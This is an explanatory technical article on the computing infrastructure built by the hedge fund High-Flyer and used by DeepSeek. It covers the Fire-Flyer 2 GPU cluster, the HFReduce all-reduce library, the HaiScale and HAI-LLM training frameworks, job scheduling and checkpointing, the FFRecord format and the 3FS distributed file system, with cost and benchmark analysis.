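# High-Flyer's infrastructure tools, from HAI-LLM to the 3FS file system, and how they were released

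## The cluster High-Flyer built and the jobs its software had to do

High-Flyer is a Chinese quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the output of mathematical models. To train those models, it built its own computing clusters and wrote much of the software they ran: a library that combines results from thousands of processors, a framework for training large language models, a job scheduler and a file system called 3FS. DeepSeek, the AI company that grew out of the fund, used the same tools to train its early language models and later released some of the tools.

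Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the fund dates its first trade from a deep-learning model to October 2016. Its research arm, High-Flyer AI, followed in 2019, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), and published code under the name HFAiLab. It built two clusters from Nvidia A100 GPUs, processors that do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. According to the journalist Eduardo Baptista, the first cluster had 1,100 A100s, cost 200 million yuan and began operating in 2020, and the second, Fire-Flyer 2, had around 10,000 A100s, cost 1 billion yuan and was completed a year later. Both were running before the United States banned exports of the chip to China in September 2022.

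Liang launched DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026) lists Tencent and the battery maker CATL among its newer backers. The fund's engineering work is hard to separate from the company's. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), the main technical account of Fire-Flyer 2, appeared under DeepSeek's name. It lists Liang as an author and credits HFAiLab's system team with core contributions.

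### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications by stored numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an open manual on training with many GPUs, divides one step of training into three parts. In the forward pass the network processes a batch of samples. In the backward pass the program works back through the layers and computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the error grows as that parameter increases. An optimizer then moves each parameter a little the other way. In its simplest form the update is

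θ ← θ − η g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small step size. Common optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients. These averages, the optimizer state, take up more memory than the parameters themselves.

On a cluster, the training step begins with reading samples from disk. Fire-Flyer 2 keeps its disks in separate storage servers. 3FS spreads the data over them, and the FFRecord file format packs the samples so that a program can fetch any one directly. The GPUs then do the computation, for which High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), a short guide for new users of the cluster, recommends hfai.nn. This is a set of faster replacements for common operations in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks.

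The plainest way to put many GPUs to work is data parallelism: every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. With n GPUs there are now n different gradients, and the copies would drift apart if each GPU applied its own. An all-reduce prevents that. It adds up the gradients from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the total, which the program divides by n:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

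Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, does the additions on the GPUs, while High-Flyer's HFReduce does them on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in each server.

The backward pass finishes the last layer of the network first, so the GPUs can exchange that layer's gradients in an all-reduce while they compute the gradients of earlier layers. If a program waits for the whole backward pass to finish, its GPUs sit idle during the exchange. HaiScale, High-Flyer's library for splitting training across GPUs, arranges this overlap. HAI-LLM is the framework the fund built specifically for large language models.

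The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and optimizer state from which training can resume. An and colleagues typically saved one every five minutes, so they lost about five minutes of work when a GPU broke. The scheduler, HAI Platform, also depends on checkpoints, because it shares the cluster by interrupting whole jobs and resuming them later. In one year of Fire-Flyer 2's operation, High-Flyer counted 1.35 million tasks and 56.74 million GPU-hours, an average of 42 GPU-hours per task.

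### Models too large for one GPU

Data parallelism requires the whole model to fit on each GPU, and large language models are too big for that. In the usual mix of number formats, training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and Adam's two averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB before it processes any text, while each A100 in Fire-Flyer 2 has 40 GB.

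One remedy is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each of n GPUs permanently stores only 1/n of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs collect the missing pieces of that layer from one another, then discard them after use. After the backward pass, each GPU receives the summed gradient for its own slice and updates only that slice. Memory per GPU for these items falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 16/n bytes. But FSDP moves about 1.5 times as much data between GPUs as plain data parallelism, according to Hugging Face.

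Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers instead. The first GPU might hold layers 1 to 4 and the second layers 5 to 8, with each passing its activations (intermediate results) to the next. Activations are fairly small, so slow links delay training less. But later GPUs sit idle until the first results reach them, and earlier ones sit idle at the end. Splitting the batch into m smaller pieces reduces this idle time. With p stages, it is (p − 1)/m of the useful time in the basic schedules, or about 9% for four stages and 32 pieces.

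Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer. If B consists of two blocks of columns, then A[B₁ B₂] = [AB₁ AB₂], and two GPUs can compute the halves separately. They must then combine partial results several times within every layer, and the next calculation cannot start until they have. This makes tensor parallelism the most sensitive of these methods to slow links. In Hugging Face's benchmarks, expanding it from one eight-GPU server to two typically reduced performance by about 43%, compared with 14% for pipeline parallelism.

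Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token, a word or fragment of one, to a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens travel to the GPUs with the right experts and back, and every GPU may need to exchange data with every other. DeepSeek adopted mixture-of-experts models early, and An and colleagues timed DeepSeekMoE-16B on Fire-Flyer 2.

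Running a trained model creates another storage job. For each token, a language model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. Keeping them in a KV cache avoids processing the same text again. DeepSeek stores these caches on disk, through a layer on top of 3FS.

### Standard cards and a shared network

The time this traffic takes depends on the wiring. PCIe is the general-purpose link that connects a server's CPU to its graphics cards, network cards and disks. NVLink is Nvidia's direct link between GPUs. For the A100, NVIDIA (2021) rates PCIe at 64 GB per second and NVLink at 600 GB per second. Nvidia sells the A100 in two forms. The SXM module plugs into a special board, and in Nvidia's DGX-A100 server, switches connect all eight modules over NVLink. The PCIe card fits an ordinary server slot, but an NVLink bridge can join these cards only in pairs.

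High-Flyer bought PCIe cards. An and colleagues explain that when they designed the cluster in 2021, popular networks such as ResNet (for images) and BERT (for text) had fewer than a billion parameters and needed only modest memory and communication. At first they also left out the NVLink bridges to save money and avoid faults, since HFReduce was enough for the training they did then. They added the bridges once language models made tensor parallelism necessary. NVLink errors later made up 5,521 of the 12,970 GPU errors they logged in a year, so their worry about faults had some basis.

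Fire-Flyer 2 has about 1,250 compute nodes (servers), each with eight A100s, two 32-core AMD CPUs and one network card that runs at 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second. A DGX-A100 has nine such cards. These cards use InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers, and support RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets them write directly into another machine's memory without either operating system handling the transfer.

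The gradient of a model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 GB, and one network card needs at least 0.08 seconds to send it. If each of the eight GPUs in a node sent its own gradient through the same card, sending them would take at least 0.64 seconds in every training step. HFReduce therefore adds up the eight gradients inside the node before sending anything.

The network between the nodes follows a fat-tree layout. Each server connects to a "leaf" switch, and each leaf switch connects to all the "spine" switches above it, with as much capacity up to the spines as down to the servers. With 40-port switches, 40 leaves and 20 spines can connect 800 servers, but High-Flyer had around 1,450, including nearly 200 for storage. An and colleagues built two trees, or zones, of about 600 compute nodes each and joined them with a small number of links, rather than adding the usual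 third layer of switches. Every storage server has two network cards, one connected to each zone, so that all compute nodes can reach the same files.

Because few links connect the two zones, the scheduler, HAI Platform, allows at most one job at a time to span both. The nodes of that job exchange gradients in a pattern where only one pair communicates between zones.

The network also carries file reads and gradients over the same cables, where many builders would buy two separate networks. A burst of reads can delay an all-reduce, and since every GPU in the job needs the sum, one late message holds them all up. An and colleagues assigned each kind of traffic to its own queue in the InfiniBand hardware. They fixed the routes in advance because they had found that routes that adapt to load spread congestion further. They also switched off the network cards' standard congestion control because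 no setting suited both HFReduce and 3FS.

### What the design saved

An and colleagues compared their cluster with a DGX-A100 cluster of the same size. Prices are in relative units, not yuan or dollars.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication per GPU, 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Matrix multiplication per GPU, Nvidia's TF32 format (trillion operations per second) | 107 | 131 |
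| Price per node | 60 | 100 |
| Power per node | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches in the cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of all servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of the network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

In the two speed tests, the PCIe card ran at about 83% of the SXM module's speed. Both have the same rated peak speed, but NVIDIA caps the 40 GB PCIe card at 250 watts and the SXM module at 400, which probably explains most of the gap. A PCIe node delivered 83% of the performance for 60% of the price, so each unit of money spent on servers bought 38% more calculation. For the whole cluster, each unit of money bought about 65% more, because the total price was only half as much. Each node also used 40% less power.

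Roughly two-thirds of the saving comes from the servers and one-third from the network. The two-zone layout contributes little of it. A three-layer network for the same PCIe servers would have cost 600 instead of 350, a large difference in the network bill but only about 2% of the total. The network is smaller mainly because eight GPUs share one network card, while the DGX design in the comparison gives every GPU its own connection and so needs 10,000.

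These are the builders' own figures, for hardware they chose in 2021, and the comparison is somewhat favorable to them. A buyer of DGX servers could have connected them with less network equipment than the table includes. The totals also exclude the cost of the software, which several dozen in-house developers wrote, though An and colleagues are surely right that this cost was a fraction of the price of thousands of GPU servers. A smaller firm renting a few dozen machines could not spread the development cost over as many machines.

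More seriously, the 83% figure describes a single GPU multiplying matrices, with no other GPU involved and no data to wait for. The design is weak when GPUs have to wait for data, because High-Flyer had economised on the parts that move it. An and colleagues put the finished system at 80% of DGX performance for half the cost, but they published no timing of the same training job on both. Whether a real job came close to that figure depended on how much communication the software could avoid or overlap with computation, and on how well it kept file traffic from interfering.

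## Training a model across thousands of GPUs: HFReduce, HaiScale, HAI-LLM and HAI Platform

### Adding gradients on the CPU

HFReduce starts while the backward pass is still running. When a layer's gradients are ready, it cuts them into chunks and copies each chunk from all eight GPUs into the server's main memory. The CPU adds the eight copies together using vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, so the server has a single gradient to send.

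The nodes combine their sums along a binary tree. Each node receives partial sums from up to two nodes below it, adds its own and passes the result up. The top node computes the total and sends it back down. With 180 nodes, the path from bottom to top has only seven or eight steps. But about half the nodes sit at the bottom of the tree and receive nothing to add on the way up, so a single tree wastes much of their network capacity. HFReduce therefore runs two trees over the same nodes, a "double binary tree", and sends half of the data through each. A node at the bottom of one tree sits higher up in the other. Each node's CPU then copies the total back to its eight GPUs. Because HFReduce works chunk by chunk, one chunk can cross the network while the CPU adds the next.

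An and colleagues compare this with NCCL's ring method, in which the GPUs pass chunks around a circle, first to add them up and then to distribute the total. They count 2n − 1 transfers for each unit of data among n GPUs, so each GPU's PCIe link carries

(2n − 1)/n

units in each direction. That is 1.875 for eight GPUs and almost 2 for hundreds. With HFReduce, the data leaves the GPU once and returns once, which takes one unit in each direction. NCCL's additions also compete with the training calculations for the GPU's processing cores. HFReduce moves data with the GPU's copy engine, a separate circuit, and leaves those cores free.

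In all-reduce tests with 186 MiB of data on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s and NCCL reached 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. At those rates, one all-reduce takes 24 to 31 milliseconds with HFReduce and 41 to 122 milliseconds with NCCL.

Halving the PCIe traffic can explain a factor of about two, but the low ends of those ranges differ by a factor of almost four. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the CPU. Engineers from AMD and Nvidia helped trace NCCL's poor results to AMD's Rome processors, which lack chained writes, a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card. These transfers reached only about 9 GiB/s on these servers, though the card can handle 25 GB/s. HFReduce avoids them by sending everything through main memory. Its lead over NCCL is therefore partly due to a limitation of one CPU generation, and would shrink on servers without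 that limitation or with NVLink between all eight GPUs.

Going through main memory creates a different limit. For each unit of gradient data, a node has to read or write main memory 24 times:

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in from eight GPUs | 0 | 8 |
| Add the eight copies | 8 | 1 |
| Exchange sums with other nodes | 3 | 2 |
| Copy the total back to eight GPUs | 2 | 0 |

The last step needs only two reads because of GDRCopy, a tool with which each of the two CPUs can read the total once into its cache and write it from there to four GPUs. Ordinary copying would need eight. The memory in each node handles about 320 GB/s in practice, so HFReduce can run at no more than

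320 / 24 ≈ 13.3 GB/s

An and colleagues put the realistic limit at about 12 GB/s after accounting for the network. Each node in the tree sends and receives the data about twice, so a 25 GB/s network card can support at most 12.5 GB/s.

The measured speed was only a little over 8 GB/s. Two of the eight GPUs share one PCIe port on the CPU, and AMD's Rome and Milan processors pass about 37.5 GB/s from such a port to the rest of the chip, although each GPU alone can send more than 27 GB/s. Split between two GPUs, 37.5 GB/s still gives each about 19 GB/s, well above 8, so the port seriously limits speed only when data flows both ways, as it does throughout an all-reduce. If the 37.5 GB/s had to cover both directions, each of the two GPUs would get about 9.4 GB/s each way, close to the measured speed. The other six GPUs have to wait for these two because the CPU can't finish a sum until all eight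 copies arrive.

The NVLink bridges that High-Flyer added later relieve both limits. Each pair of GPUs first adds its gradients over the bridge, so the CPU receives four copies instead of eight. The CPU then sends half of the total to each GPU in a pair, and the two GPUs swap halves over the bridge. By the same count as before, this cuts the memory operations from 24 to about 16. With the bridges, HFReduce exceeded 10 GB/s.

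### Keeping the GPUs busy with HaiScale

HaiScale lets PyTorch users adopt HFReduce by changing a line or two of code. According to High-Flyer's *haiscale.ddp* documentation, HaiScale's data-parallel tool wraps HFReduce and works the same way as PyTorch's own. The tool overlaps the all-reduce with the backward pass, and users can also add up gradients locally over several batches and exchange them only once.

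An and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image-recognition network. Training took half as long as it did with PyTorch's tool and NCCL, and speed per GPU fell by only about 12% when the number of GPUs rose from 32 to 512. VGG16 is a favorable test because its gradient is large for the amount of calculation it needs. A network that spends less of its time on communication would gain less.

For fully sharded training (FSDP), HaiScale collects the parameters of one layer while computing another. It also updates parameters during the backward pass and manages GPU memory to leave fewer unusable gaps. It trained GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, in nearly half the time PyTorch's version took. But the model has only about 350 million parameters, which need less than 6 GB with Adam, so it fits easily on a single 40 GB card. The test is therefore weak evidence of how HaiScale performs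 on models that require sharding.

In *haiscale*, a post on High-Flyer's blog, 小杞 (2022) describes three pipeline schedules. GPipe finishes the forward pass for every piece of the batch before it starts any backward pass, so each GPU must store activations for all the pieces. PipeDream alternates forward and backward passes, which lets a GPU discard a piece's activations sooner. Interleaved 1F1B ("one forward, one backward") also alternates, but gives each GPU several smaller groups of layers. 小杞 recommends PipeDream for medium-sized models such as GPT-2 Medium and the interleaved schedule for models the size of GPT-3. Users can combine pipelines with data parallelism, for example by using 16 GPUs to hold two copies of a model, each spread over eight. If GPU memory still runs out, HaiScale can move a chosen share of the activations to main memory and fetch them back for the backward pass.

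The single network card in each node was a problem for pipelines. If a node's eight GPUs finish their stages together, they all need to send activations through the card at once. HaiScale assigns the GPUs in a node to different copies of the model and staggers their timing so that they take turns using the card.

The published scaling tests are:

| Model | Method | GPUs | Seconds per step | Stated efficiency | Efficiency from step times |
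|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Data parallelism | 32 to 512 | – | 88% | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | FSDP | 16 to 128 | – | 95% | – |
| LLaMA-13B | 4-stage pipeline | 64 to 512 | 64.118 to 9.717 | 91% | 82% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 10-stage pipeline | 40 to 320 | 79.615 to 10.71 | 92.92% | 92.92% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 10-stage pipeline | 40 to 640 | 79.615 to 6.535 | 76.14% | 76.14% |

In the two language-model tests at the bottom of the table, the total work per step stayed the same, so with perfect scaling, eight times as many GPUs would take one-eighth of the time. Efficiency is the actual speedup divided by the factor by which the number of GPUs increased. This formula exactly matches both of the paper's percentages for DeepSeekMoE-16B, but not its 91% for Meta's LLaMA-13B. The LLaMA-13B step times give a speedup of 64.118 / 9.717, or 6.6, and 6.6 / 8 is 82%, so either a step time or the percentage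 in the paper is wrong.

Some of the loss comes from idle time in the pipelines. With four GPUs per copy of LLaMA-13B, 512 GPUs hold 128 copies, so a batch of 4,096 text sequences (about 8.4 million tokens) gives each copy 32. If each sequence is processed as one piece, the idle time is 3/32 of the useful time, or 9%, compared with about 1% on 64 GPUs. That would account for a little under half of the loss. A larger batch would reduce the idle time, but batches much larger than this one tend to add little learning per step.

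The step times also give a rough estimate of how much of the GPUs' speed training used. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so LLaMA-13B ran at about 160 trillion operations per second per GPU on 64 GPUs and 130 trillion on 512. That is 60% to 72% of the 220 trillion the same cards reached in the bare matrix multiplication test, a good result for such cheap networking. DeepSeekMoE-16B uses about 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, so by the same calculation it reached only about 100 trillion operations per second per GPU on 40 GPUs and 76 trillion on 640.

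Each of these training tests used at most 640 of the cluster's 10,000 GPUs. An and colleagues did not compare HaiScale with Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, the established tools for training large language models.

### HAI-LLM and DeepSeek's later models

High-Flyer announced HAI-LLM on 27 June 2023 as an efficient, lightweight tool for training large models that makes better use of a GPU cluster. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), the report on DeepSeek's first general language models, lists data, tensor and pipeline parallelism among HAI-LLM's methods, plus sequence parallelism, which divides some of the remaining work by position in the text. HAI-LLM also used ZeRO-1, a lighter form of sharding that splits the optimizer state between GPUs while leaving each GPU's parameters whole. It could resume a job with the model divided differently among the GPUs, which helped when the number of free machines changed.

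HAI-LLM's relation to HaiScale is unclear. The two offer many of the same methods, and HaiScale is older by at least six months. An and colleagues, writing in 2024, describe language-model training under the name HaiScale and never mention HAI-LLM, although DeepSeek was already saying that it trained its models with HAI-LLM. HAI-LLM may be a layer on top of HaiScale or a separate program based on its ideas.

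*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes HAI-LLM running on different hardware, a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs with NVLink between all eight GPUs in each node. NVLink removed most of the PCIe bottleneck HFReduce had been designed around. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek split it into 16 pipeline stages, spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, and did not use tensor parallelism.

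The main difficulty was now the traffic between experts, which took about as long as the computation. To overlap the two, DeepSeek designed a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, in which each GPU works on the forward pass of one piece of the batch and the backward pass of another at the same time. While tokens from one piece travel to their experts, the GPU computes on the other. To keep both kinds of work available, DualPipe feeds pieces into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU therefore holds two stages of the model, one for each direction, so the cluster stores two copies of the parameters.

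DualPipe also reduces idle time. Let p be the number of stages, F the time for one forward pass through a stage, B the time for a backward pass, and W the part of B that computes gradients for the parameters. FB is the time for a forward and a backward pass run together. The idle time per GPU is then

ordinary 1F1B: (p − 1)(F + B)

DualPipe: (p/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W)

Suppose a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, a full backward pass takes 2, the part of the backward pass that computes weight gradients takes 1, and an overlapped forward and backward pass takes 3. With 16 pipeline stages, the ordinary schedule wastes 45 units of time and DualPipe wastes 14. One drawback was that DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800 for moving data, which left fewer for computation. HFReduce had avoided this kind of drawback on the A100.

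DeepSeek still builds on this system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which presents models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes a training framework based on the one for V3, with DualPipe adjusted for a new type of connection between layers. These connections increase traffic between pipeline stages, but the adjustments limited the added time to 6.7% of an overlapped pipeline stage. GPUs also now exchange the experts' gradients in a 16-bit format, which halves the traffic, and each GPU adds up what it receives in 32 bits, so rounding errors do not build up along a tree or ring.

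*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a rule for when computation can hide the traffic between experts. For the largest V4 model, each GB/s of network bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A Fire-Flyer 2 node has eight GPUs, each performing 220 trillion operations per second, so it would need about 290 GB/s if all of the traffic left the node. Its one network card provides 25 GB/s. HFReduce cannot reduce this traffic, because tokens sent to different experts are separate messages that a CPU cannot add together. An and colleagues therefore planned one network card per GPU for their next cluster, designed for mixture-of-experts models.

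### Sharing the cluster

HAI Platform decides which jobs run. It allocates whole nodes, each with eight GPUs and labeled by hardware type and network zone. This avoids interference between jobs on the same server, but a job that needs only one GPU leaves the other seven idle, which gives users a reason to write parallel programs.

The platform gives each job a slice of time and can interrupt it when other work needs the nodes. In *hfai.pl*, a guide for PyTorch Lightning users, Freja (2022) shows how a program must handle an interruption. After each training step, one process on the first node checks for a signal to suspend. If it finds one, the program saves a checkpoint and notifies the platform that it is ready to stop. It has at most five seconds before the platform stops it by force. When nodes are free again, the platform restarts the program, which loads the checkpoint and continues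 from the saved step.

An and colleagues report that the platform helps the cluster reach 99% utilization, without defining the term. It probably means the share of available nodes with a job on them, which would count a GPU waiting for data as occupied. Even by that definition, the figure is hard to reconcile with High-Flyer's count of 56.74 million GPU-hours in one year, about 65% of what 10,000 GPUs could provide. Fewer GPUs may have been in service that year, or the 99% may cover a shorter period.

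DeepSeek has kept the principle in its V4 cluster, where the scheduler can interrupt any task at any time, including those in which a model writes answers for its own further training. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would bias the training data toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek therefore records every token as the model produces it and resumes each interrupted answer where it stopped.

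### Checkpoints and hardware failures

A five-second limit is hard to meet with a large model. *hfai.checkpoint* (小杞, 2022) describes an approach in which each of N GPUs writes 1/N of the parameters and optimizer state, so all the nodes save at once. The later checkpoint manager copies the data from the GPUs to main memory and writes it to the 3FS file system while training continues. It also records the position of every block of numbers in the checkpoint, so that a restarted job can quickly find the blocks it needs.

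An and colleagues measured writing speeds of more than 10 GiB/s per node. A checkpoint of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 14 bytes per parameter (the usual 16 without the gradient), or about 170 GiB. If eight nodes each write an equal share at 10 GiB/s, and 3FS can absorb it all, saving takes

170 / (8 × 10) ≈ 2.1 seconds

A single node would need 17 seconds and miss the deadline.

Failures are frequent enough to justify saving every five minutes. Apart from the NVLink errors, most of the 12,970 GPU errors in the yearly log had codes that usually indicate a software problem, such as a program trying to access memory it isn't allowed to use. These made up 55% of the total, although damaged data in memory can trigger the same codes. Errors caught by the GPUs' memory checks made up about 2%, and failures that required a GPU reset or a reboot made up less than 0.5%.

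A separate count of memory and network faults, excluding NVLink errors, lists 292 from October 2023 to March 2024, or about 1.6 a day. Broken network connections caused 30% of them. If such faults are spread evenly across compute nodes, a job on 64 nodes would have one about every 12 days. NVLink errors were far more common, at about 15 a day across the cluster, though one faulty bridge could produce many of them. High-Flyer's choice of bridges may not be the cause, since An and colleagues cite a study of another data center where NVLink accounted for 54 of 103 failures. But these shares don't show which cluster had more failures per GPU.

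Some faults produce no error message. An and colleagues found GPUs that miscalculated or corrupted data without triggering the memory checks, which made the affected models' gradients suddenly grow or kept training from converging. They therefore test the nodes every week and remove any that fail. The tests check every byte of GPU memory, run large matrix multiplications with the memory full, and measure the speed of the CPU's memory, the NVLink bridges and the storage system.

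## Storing and reading the data: the 3FS file system and the FFRecord format

A training program normally shuffles its samples before each pass through a dataset, because networks learn poorly from long runs of similar examples. The file system therefore receives requests for small pieces of data scattered across the dataset. Most file systems speed up reading by keeping recently read data in memory and fetching whatever comes next in the file. Neither method helps with shuffled samples, because the program won't need a sample again until the next pass, and the next sample is rarely stored next to the last one.

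Suppose a cache holds the most recently read fraction c of a dataset, and the program reshuffles the data for each pass. The share of reads that the cache can serve is then

c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

which is about 0.5% for a cache that holds a tenth of the data, and only 15% for one that holds half. Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, so a cache helps them even less.

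High-Flyer made reading from solid-state drives (SSDs) fast enough to do without a cache. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's 3FS installation as having no memory cache of its own. According to the project's introductory page, DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System*, any compute node can read any training sample directly, so users don't have to prefetch a dataset or shuffle it in advance.

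### FFRecord

Image datasets often come as millions of small files. Opening a file requires a lookup by name before any data moves, and for a file of a few kilobytes the lookup can take longer than the read. FFRecord packs the small files into a few large ones. HFAiLab gives this layout for a file with N samples:

| Part | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 4 | A number for detecting damage to the header |
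| N | 8 | The number of samples |
| Checksums | 4N | One for each sample |
| Offsets | 8N | The position in the file where each sample starts |
| Samples | varies | The data, one sample after another |

The header for a million samples takes about 12 MB, small enough to keep in memory. To fetch sample i, the reader looks up where samples i and i + 1 start and reads the bytes between those positions. It can then recompute the checksum to check that the data is intact. *在 MM 系列框架上使用 FFRecord* ("Using FFRecord with the MM frameworks") (小杞, 2022) contrasts this with TFRecord, the format of Google's TensorFlow library, which has no such index and suits reading from start to finish.

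A program can request a whole batch by passing a list of sample numbers. The reader submits these requests together through Linux's asynchronous I/O, so the SSDs can work on many of them at once. The accompanying data loader can also start partway through a pass, so a job that HAI Platform interrupted can skip the samples it has already used, provided it reproduces the same shuffled order.

For software designed to read ordinary files and folders, FFRecord can pack an entire folder and still let programs find each file by name. 小杞 describes an adapter for MMDetection and MMSegmentation, two popular image-analysis libraries whose loading code is hard to change. Users pack the dataset once and edit a configuration file so that the library reads from the packed copy.

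### How 3FS finds and delivers data

3FS runs on 180 storage nodes in Fire-Flyer 2, each with sixteen 15.36 TB SSDs. The software has four parts. A storage service on each node reads and writes the SSDs. Metadata services handle file names, folders and sizes, and a client on each compute node handles requests from the programs running there. The cluster manager tracks which machines are working, using regular signals from the metadata and storage services. Every part of the system fetches the current configuration from it. Several managers run at once, with one in charge, so that another can take over if that one fails.

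3FS keeps its metadata in a separate database, a transactional key-value store such as FoundationDB. Every file and folder has an ID number. One table gives the ID for each combination of parent folder and name, and another gives the size and location of the item with that ID. To find /data/images.ffr, a metadata service looks up "data" in the top folder, then looks up "images.ffr" under the ID for "data". "Transactional" means the database makes a group of changes completely or not at all. Moving a file requires removing one entry and adding another, so this guarantee prevents a crash from leaving the file without a name. Because the metadata services store nothing themselves, many can run in parallel and any one can handle any request.

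3FS cuts the contents of each file into chunks of equal size. BestHub's *Inside DeepSeek 3FS* gives a range of 64 KiB to 64 MiB. Each chunk belongs to a chain, an ordered list of "storage targets" that all hold the same data. A target is a share of one SSD. When a program creates a file, the metadata service picks a starting position s in the cluster's table of chains and a number k of chains to use. Chunk j, counting from zero, then goes to chain

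s + (j mod k)

Suppose the chunks are 4 MiB, s is 100 and k is 8. A sample that starts 50 MiB into the file lies in chunk 12, which is on chain 104. The client can calculate this itself, so after opening a file it can read from it without further lookups. It sends its request to any target on the chain.

Each SSD holds targets from several chains and shares them with different partner SSDs. If an SSD fails, its work spreads over all of those partners. *Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)* (Yang and Li, 2025) gives an example in which the load on each remaining SSD rises by 20%, because five drives share the work of a sixth. With a single fixed partner, that partner's load would double.

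A batch of samples usually comes from many storage nodes. If they all send data at once, they overwhelm the client's network card, a problem called incast. Even one storage node can send 50 GB/s through its two cards, while a compute node in Fire-Flyer 2 can receive only 25 GB/s. High-Flyer had switched off the network cards' standard congestion control, so 3FS has to prevent incast itself. After reading the data from its SSD, a storage service requests permission from the client to transmit. The client limits how many services can transmit at once. A service with permission sends the data by RDMA, then a short message that it has finished.

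This extra exchange delays every read. An and colleagues accepted the delay because they couldn't sustain high throughput without the exchange. The delay has little effect on training, since a data loader can request the next batch while the GPUs are still working on the current one. It would have more effect on a program that must finish one small read before issuing the next.

Programs can use 3FS in two ways. The simpler one is to mount it like a local disk through FUSE, a Linux mechanism for file systems that run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program can then use 3FS without changes, but each request passes from the program to the kernel, then to the 3FS client and back, and the kernel copies the data along the way. With thousands of small reads per second, this overhead can limit speed more than the SSDs do.

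The other way is USRBIO, a programming interface that bypasses the kernel for reads and writes. The program and the 3FS client share a region of memory. The program places a batch of requests there, the client picks them up, and the data arrives by RDMA in a part of that memory the program can use directly. According to BestHub, USRBIO has three to five times the throughput of the FUSE client. Programmers have to rewrite their reading code for 3FS, which is worthwhile for a data loader or a checkpoint manager but not for most everyday tools.

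### Writing, and what the design gives up

Writes follow a protocol called CRAQ (Chain Replication with Apportioned Queries). The client sends its request to the first target on the chain, the head, whose storage service fetches the data from the client's memory by RDMA. *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System* explains that each storage node then forwards the write to the next target in the chain. The earlier targets treat the new version as pending and also keep the old one until the last target, the tail, has the new version. The tail commits the new version and sends a confirmation back up the chain. Each target commits in turn, and the head then notifies the client that the write is complete.

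A target that has only a committed version can serve a read immediately, because no other copy can hold a newer committed version known to the client. If the target has a pending version, the original CRAQ design has it query the tail for the current version. 3FS instead returns a notice that a write is in progress, and the client can wait briefly and retry. Training data rarely changes once written, so this seldom happens and nearly every read can use any copy. In older chain replication, only the tail serves reads, so adding copies makes the data safer but doesn't make reads faster.

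Writing uses more network bandwidth than reading. With two copies, each byte enters a storage node's network card twice, once at the head and once at the tail. The 360 cards can receive 9 TB/s in total, so the cluster can accept at most 4.5 TB/s of new data, even if the SSDs keep up. Yang and Li warn that write throughput "may be much lower than other design" choices would allow. But High-Flyer mainly wrote checkpoints, which 3FS could save in seconds.

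3FS is less suited to small changes inside existing files. According to another article on BestHub, it handles them by allocating a new chunk, reading the old one and writing out the modified contents. Changing 4 KiB in a 4 MiB chunk can therefore require writing a thousand times as much data to every copy. Administrators can choose smaller chunks for particular folders, which reduces the waste but gives 3FS more chunks to track. The system works well for large files that programs write once and read many times, but it would be a poor choice for a database that constantly updates scattered records.

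Keeping two full copies also halves the SSDs' usable space, from 44.2 PB to 22.1 PB. Many large storage systems instead use erasure coding, which might split data into eight pieces and add two calculated ones. That would leave 80% of the space usable, and the data would survive the loss of any two pieces. But rebuilding a lost piece means reading several others, and High-Flyer wanted every copy to be available for reading. Full copies make sense for a cluster whose GPUs cost far more than its disks, though less so for an archive.

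3FS also handles small files inefficiently. It can keep them on fewer chains, but every file still needs its own metadata lookups. FFRecord avoids most of these lookups for training data, but other users have to pack their files or accept the overhead.

### DeepSeek's own benchmarks

DeepSeek published three results with the code:

| Test | Storage nodes | Client nodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
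| Large reads, with training jobs running | 180, each with two 200 Gbps cards | About 500, each with one 200 Gbps card | 6.6 TiB/s in total |
| Sorting | 25, each with two 400 Gbps cards | 50, each with one 200 Gbps card | 110.5 TiB in 30 min 14 s |
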